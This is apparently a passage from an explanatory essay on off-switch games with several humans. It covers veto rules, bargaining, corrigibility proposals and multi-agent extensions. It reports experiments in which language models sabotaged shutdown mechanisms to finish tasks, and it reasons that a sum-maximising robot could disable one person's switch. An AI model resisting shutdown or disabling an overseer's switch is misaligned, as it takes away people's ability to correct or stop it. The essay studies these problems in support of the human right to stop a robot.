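Ana is perfectly rational, but letting her decide is the worst of the four options because she allows the change only when it hurts Ben more than it helps her. Judged by their total utility, she behaves exactly like an anti-rational type, and Ben behaves like a rational one. The robot therefore has a reason to disable Ana's switch and keep Ben's.

The robot could still learn from Ana without obeying her. If she said honestly that she liked the change, the robot could infer that Ben would hate it, and could then leave the room alone. This would also give an expected total of 0.5. But once Ana realised that the robot did the opposite of what she asked, she would have a reason to lie.

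Letting one person decide gives the highest possible total if that person always has more at stake than everyone else combined, because their utility then has the same sign as the total. The robot needs a common unit for everyone's utilities to identify this person. If we divide Ben's utilities by four, letting Ana decide is worth 0.25 and letting Ben decide is worth −0.25. Giving the switch to whoever has the most at stake also rewards people for exaggerating their stakes.

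### Giving both of them a switch

Suppose either housemate can stop the robot. It then goes ahead only with plans they both like, so their total utility is never lower than if it had stayed off. This holds for any positive weights on their utilities, so the robot doesn't need a common unit to compare them. But a veto can also block plans that would raise the total. If a plan is worth 3 to Ben and −1 to Ana, she stops it, and they miss a total gain of 2.

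Alternatively, the robot could stop only if both Ana and Ben press the switch. It would then stop only plans that both dislike, so it would never do worse than acting without asking. However, it would go ahead with a plan worth −3 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

Which rule is better depends on what people could gain or lose. The table shows expected totals for two kinds of plan, assuming each housemate is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the other.

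| | Each gains 3 or loses 1 | Each gains 1 or loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | −2 |
| Let Ana decide | 2 | 0 |
| Either can stop the robot | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Only both together can stop it | 2.5 | −0.5 |

One objection should be enough to stop the robot if the possible losses are large compared with the gains, but not if they are small.

If the robot maximises the smaller of the two people's gains instead of their sum, letting either person stop it is always best. The smaller gain is positive exactly when neither person objects, so the expected value of this rule is E[max(min(u₁, u₂), 0)]. This is the one-human result with min(u₁, u₂) in place of u.

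These guarantees assume that Ana and Ben know what a plan is worth to them. Each expected to gain from the job on the shed, for example, so neither would have stopped it, even though it was certain to lower their total utility.

When there is only one plan to allow or stop, nobody gains by pressing the switch dishonestly, but Ana can still use her switch to bargain. Suppose Ben gains 3 from a plan and Ana loses 1. He could offer to do a chore that raises her utility by 2 and lowers his by 2. Each would then gain 1, whereas neither would gain anything if she stopped the plan. But she could also refuse to allow the plan unless he gave her nearly all of his gain.

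### A right to stop the robot

Adding utilities does not in itself give a robot a reason to obey Ana when she objects to a plan. If the robot is sure the plan is worth 3 to Ben and −1 to her, obeying her lowers the total by 2. Designers who want her to be able to stop the robot anyway must give her a right to do so that does not depend on the sum.

One reason to leave the decision to a human is that the robot's sum may be wrong. The robot may overestimate how much Ben cares, or leave Ana's migraines out of its list of types. The same error can then lead it both to choose a bad plan and to ignore Ana when she tries to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related point that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and building one is an unsolved problem. The paper offers a way to make an AI accept shutdown whatever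 its goal.

Adding a reward for obedience to the sum doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for obeying a stop command. It will still disobey for a task worth 12, or for six tasks worth 2 each. Benavoli and colleagues note that no finite reward is large enough for every list of tasks, while an infinite one would leave the robot unable to compare tasks. They solve this with a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the command and considers the tasks only to break ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate values in a strict order, because training that reduces everything to one learned score cannot guarantee that obeying the off switch will outweigh the task.

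The problem also occurs in practice. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which older language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over what users type.

Another reason for a right to stop the robot, which applies even if the sum is correct, is that Ben's gain of 3 does not compensate Ana for her loss. If the robot plans to search her bedroom for Ben's missing keys, many people would say that she may refuse, however much he wants them. The argument is much weaker if she wants to stop the robot from cooking Ben's lunch because she dislikes the noise. This right is therefore easier to defend when it covers what the robot does to a person or their belongings than when it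 covers everything the robot does.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires the robot to shut down on request only in specified circumstances. Benavoli and colleagues point out that we can safely switch off an aeroplane's autopilot because a pilot is there to take over. The robot also needs a safe way to stop, such as putting the pan down first.

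Designers must also decide what happens if Ana says "stop" and Ben says "carry on". A forum post, *a structural similarity between two open corrigibility*, discusses whether a team of humans can jointly direct an AI that accepts correction. When one person changes their mind, the AI should normally follow the latest instruction. But if five people vote A, A, A, A and B in turn, following the latest instruction means doing B, although four of the five want A. The post suggests treating votes on the same question as simultaneous. For stop commands, the robot can avoid depending on the order by staying off until everyone who pressed the switch agrees to restart it. This favours whoever wants to stop, as a right to stop the robot implies.

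### Later models

Most extensions of the off-switch game add robots or rounds rather than humans. Agrawal and colleagues study several robots with one human, and show that robots that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. If the value of the robots' joint actions is the sum of the values of their separate actions, individual deference is enough to ensure group deference, but it can be insufficient when the actions interact. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also has several agents and one human. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a single AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking one human.

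Some models include several humans but address other questions. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives each human their own machine. The model by Fickinger and colleagues has one robot for many people but does not cover who may stop the robot.

Writers on AI governance treat the question of who should decide as open. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the questions of which authorities should control an off switch for AI development and what the chain of command should be. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers, operators and users may all have claims on the same system, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a political and ethical choice. It also distinguishes an AI that defers to people with legitimate authority from one that obeys anybody, and describes building the first kind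 while preventing misuse as an unsolved problem.
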